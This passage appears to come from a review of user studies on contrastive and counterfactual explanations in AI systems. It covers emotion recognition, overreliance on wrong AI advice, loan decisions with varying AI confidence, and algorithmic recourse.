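Zhang and Lim planned to use artificial versions of each clip, altered to express another emotion, but a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 31% of these, so they used real recordings instead. They used only clips that the AI had labelled correctly, and they hid its label during the main trials, because people in a pilot study had copied it without studying the explanation.

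Participants who heard the recordings and saw the cues put significantly more confidence in the correct emotion than those without explanations (p = 0.0007). Recordings alone had a weaker effect (p = 0.016), which did not meet the study's strict threshold of 0.005. The coloured bar didn't help, and neither did all three together. Adding the bar seems to have cancelled the benefit of the recordings and cues, perhaps because there was too much to take in.

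Participants rated the full set of explanations as more helpful than no explanation, although it didn't improve their answers. They also rated the recordings, with or without cues, as more helpful than no explanation, and the bar as slightly more helpful. The comparison group rated the system lowest, which is unsurprising because it had given them no help during the main trials.

The recordings may have worked more as reference material than as explanations of a classifier. One participant described narrowing down the possible emotions, listening to an example of each and choosing the best match, much as a birdwatcher uses a field guide. The result still supports using contrast to help people tell classes apart, especially when it puts the difference into words. It doesn't show that contrast works better than a one-sided explanation, because no group heard only examples of the correct emotion.

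Zhang and Lim found no evidence that contrast helped more with the harder emotions. Their statistical analysis included the emotion and showed no significant interactions, though with eight emotions and five groups they could have missed one. Participants disagreed about the closest pair, neutral and calm. One found the recordings helpful for telling them apart, while another, in an earlier interview study, found the two clips too similar for the comparison to be useful. The second participant had no list of cues. For classes this close, an example may not be enough without a description of what to listen for.

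### Following wrong advice

Overreliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with the four questions where they had made the AI give a bad suggestion. Contrastive explanations made no significant difference. Participants followed the bad suggestions 58% of the time with one-sided explanations, 58% with predicted foils, 54% with random foils and 59% when they had chosen first.

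Some of these people would have made the same mistake alone, because the bad suggestion was one that laypeople often choose. But the advice also lowered accuracy on these questions, from 29% among participants without AI help to 14% among those with it.

Earlier research had found that people who commit to an answer first are less likely to follow bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this protection disappeared because the explanation addressed the participant's own answer and argued that the AI's was better. Such an argument can persuade people even when the AI is wrong. In the insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people given contrastive explanations also followed wrong advice more often than people given no explanation.

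The design also made it hard for contrast to help, because when the AI was wrong, the foil was wrong too, and usually a worse choice. Participants who rejected the AI's suggestion were more likely to pick the foil if they had seen one, even a random one. Naming an alternative therefore draws people towards it, which in this experiment could only lead them to a wrong answer.

In a real close call, by contrast, drawing attention to the runner-up could reduce overreliance. If the app gives "hairy" a probability of 55% and "downy" 45%, and these figures are accurate, the runner-up is right whenever the label is wrong. The best foil may therefore depend on its purpose. The app should use the species a birdwatcher wrongly has in mind if the aim is to correct her misconception, but the runner-up if the aim is to help her catch the app's mistakes, because that is the species most likely to be correct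 when the label is wrong. It should also give the evidence for both species, because an explanation that gives evidence only for the app's label will persuade her equally well when the label is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues mention a fact-checking study in which people relied less on a language model's errors when they saw reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false.

They also recommend showing contrastive explanations when the AI is confident, so that it doesn't teach people false information. This is nearly the opposite of reserving them for borderline cases. The advice makes sense for explanations like theirs, which defend the AI's choice, because that choice is often wrong in close calls.

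In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) varied the AI's confidence directly. They asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw the same information plus an explanation: similar past applications, feature attributions, a rule, or three counterfactuals with the changed details highlighted. After eight practice cases, participants decided eight more. The AI was right about five of these and wrong about three.

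Confidence strongly affected how often participants with AI help agreed with the AI's predictions. They agreed in about 84% of the high-confidence cases and 61% of the low-confidence ones. But they were not good at spotting errors, and followed the wrong predictions 77% of the time. Among the four low-confidence cases, they agreed most often with the one prediction that was wrong.

Cau and Spano found mixed results for counterfactuals. People who saw them found the AI's information harder to understand than people who saw that information without an explanation. They also found their explanations harder to understand than people with feature attributions found theirs. Yet they may have made better decisions. Cau and Spano write in their abstract that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy", but the main result (p = 0.015) missed their preset threshold of 0.01. The result for feature attributions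 came nearly as close (p = 0.035).

Counterfactuals may have reduced overreliance, according to a follow-up analysis that separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. If the wrong cases were the baseline, as the figures suggest, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong and by only 0.03 when it was right. Because there were only two possible answers, people who decided correctly when the AI was wrong had to reject its advice. Cau and Spano emphasize another interpretation more, that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions. With only three wrong cases and 48 people per group, the evidence for reduced overreliance is more a reason to run another experiment than a finding.

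The study is also one of the few experiments that could have shown that contrast helps more near the boundary. Cau and Spano found no significant interaction between the AI's confidence and the type of explanation for accuracy, reliance or how difficult people found the decision, so counterfactuals didn't clearly help more when confidence was low. The test was imperfect because each group was small, and because the confidence figure reflected how much the model had been able to learn about similar cases, which is only loosely related to the margin.

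### Counterfactuals as instructions

Counterfactuals seem most naturally suited to people who want to reverse a decision, and such people rated them highly in several of the studies of loans and health risks. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested whether counterfactuals guide these people well. In this field, "recourse" means being able to get a bad outcome changed.

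Participants played a careers adviser helping students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants could pick up to four courses, each worth one extra star, from a timetable covering three semesters. They aimed to get the student accepted as soon as possible and earned a larger bonus for quicker success.

For some students, participants saw a counterfactual, a set of star ratings that would have led to acceptance. For others, they saw "reason codes", a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most. Banks use similar lists to explain credit scores. Reason codes are one-sided explanations because they don't describe a successful application.

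The classifier had no information about the timetable. In half the cases, the student could follow the counterfactual in two semesters. In the other half, the student needed three semesters to follow it, although another combination of courses would have worked in two.

| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful applications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters, timetable fits the counterfactual | 2.00 | 2.08 |
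| Average semesters, timetable doesn't fit | 2.90 | 2.47 |

Counterfactuals didn't make success more likely, and they delayed it when the timetable didn't fit. Most participants had simply followed the counterfactual. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so the average of 2.90 with counterfactuals means that about nine in ten took three, compared with about half with reason codes.

They missed an alternative that follows from the classifier's weights. The most important skill had a weight of 0.8 and the next 0.5, so three courses in the top skill add 2.4 points to a student's score. Two courses in each of these skills add 2.6 points and would do at least as well. A counterfactual that recommends the three courses doesn't show this alternative, while a ranking of the skills at least suggests where to look for it. A single counterfactual has the same weakness in tests of understanding.

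Even so, 74% of the participants preferred counterfactuals. This is understandable, because a counterfactual gave them a definite plan and they may not have realised that a quicker one existed.

In a later experiment, showing two counterfactuals instead of one helped. Applications succeeded more often than with reason codes, but still took longer when the timetable didn't fit. Researchers who study recourse nearly always assume a single counterfactual, and Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that they should look beyond it.

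The task suited reason codes in one respect, because the classifier added up weighted skills and a single ranking was therefore correct for every student. In a classifier where the importance of a skill depends on the others, a short list could mislead people. The experiment also kept the distance to the boundary constant, since every student needed at least three more stars. A student who needed only one would have fewer courses to arrange and would probably lose less by following the counterfactual. A student far from the boundary has more routes to choose from and more reasons outside the classifier's inputs to prefer one of them, such as a job, a child or the rent.
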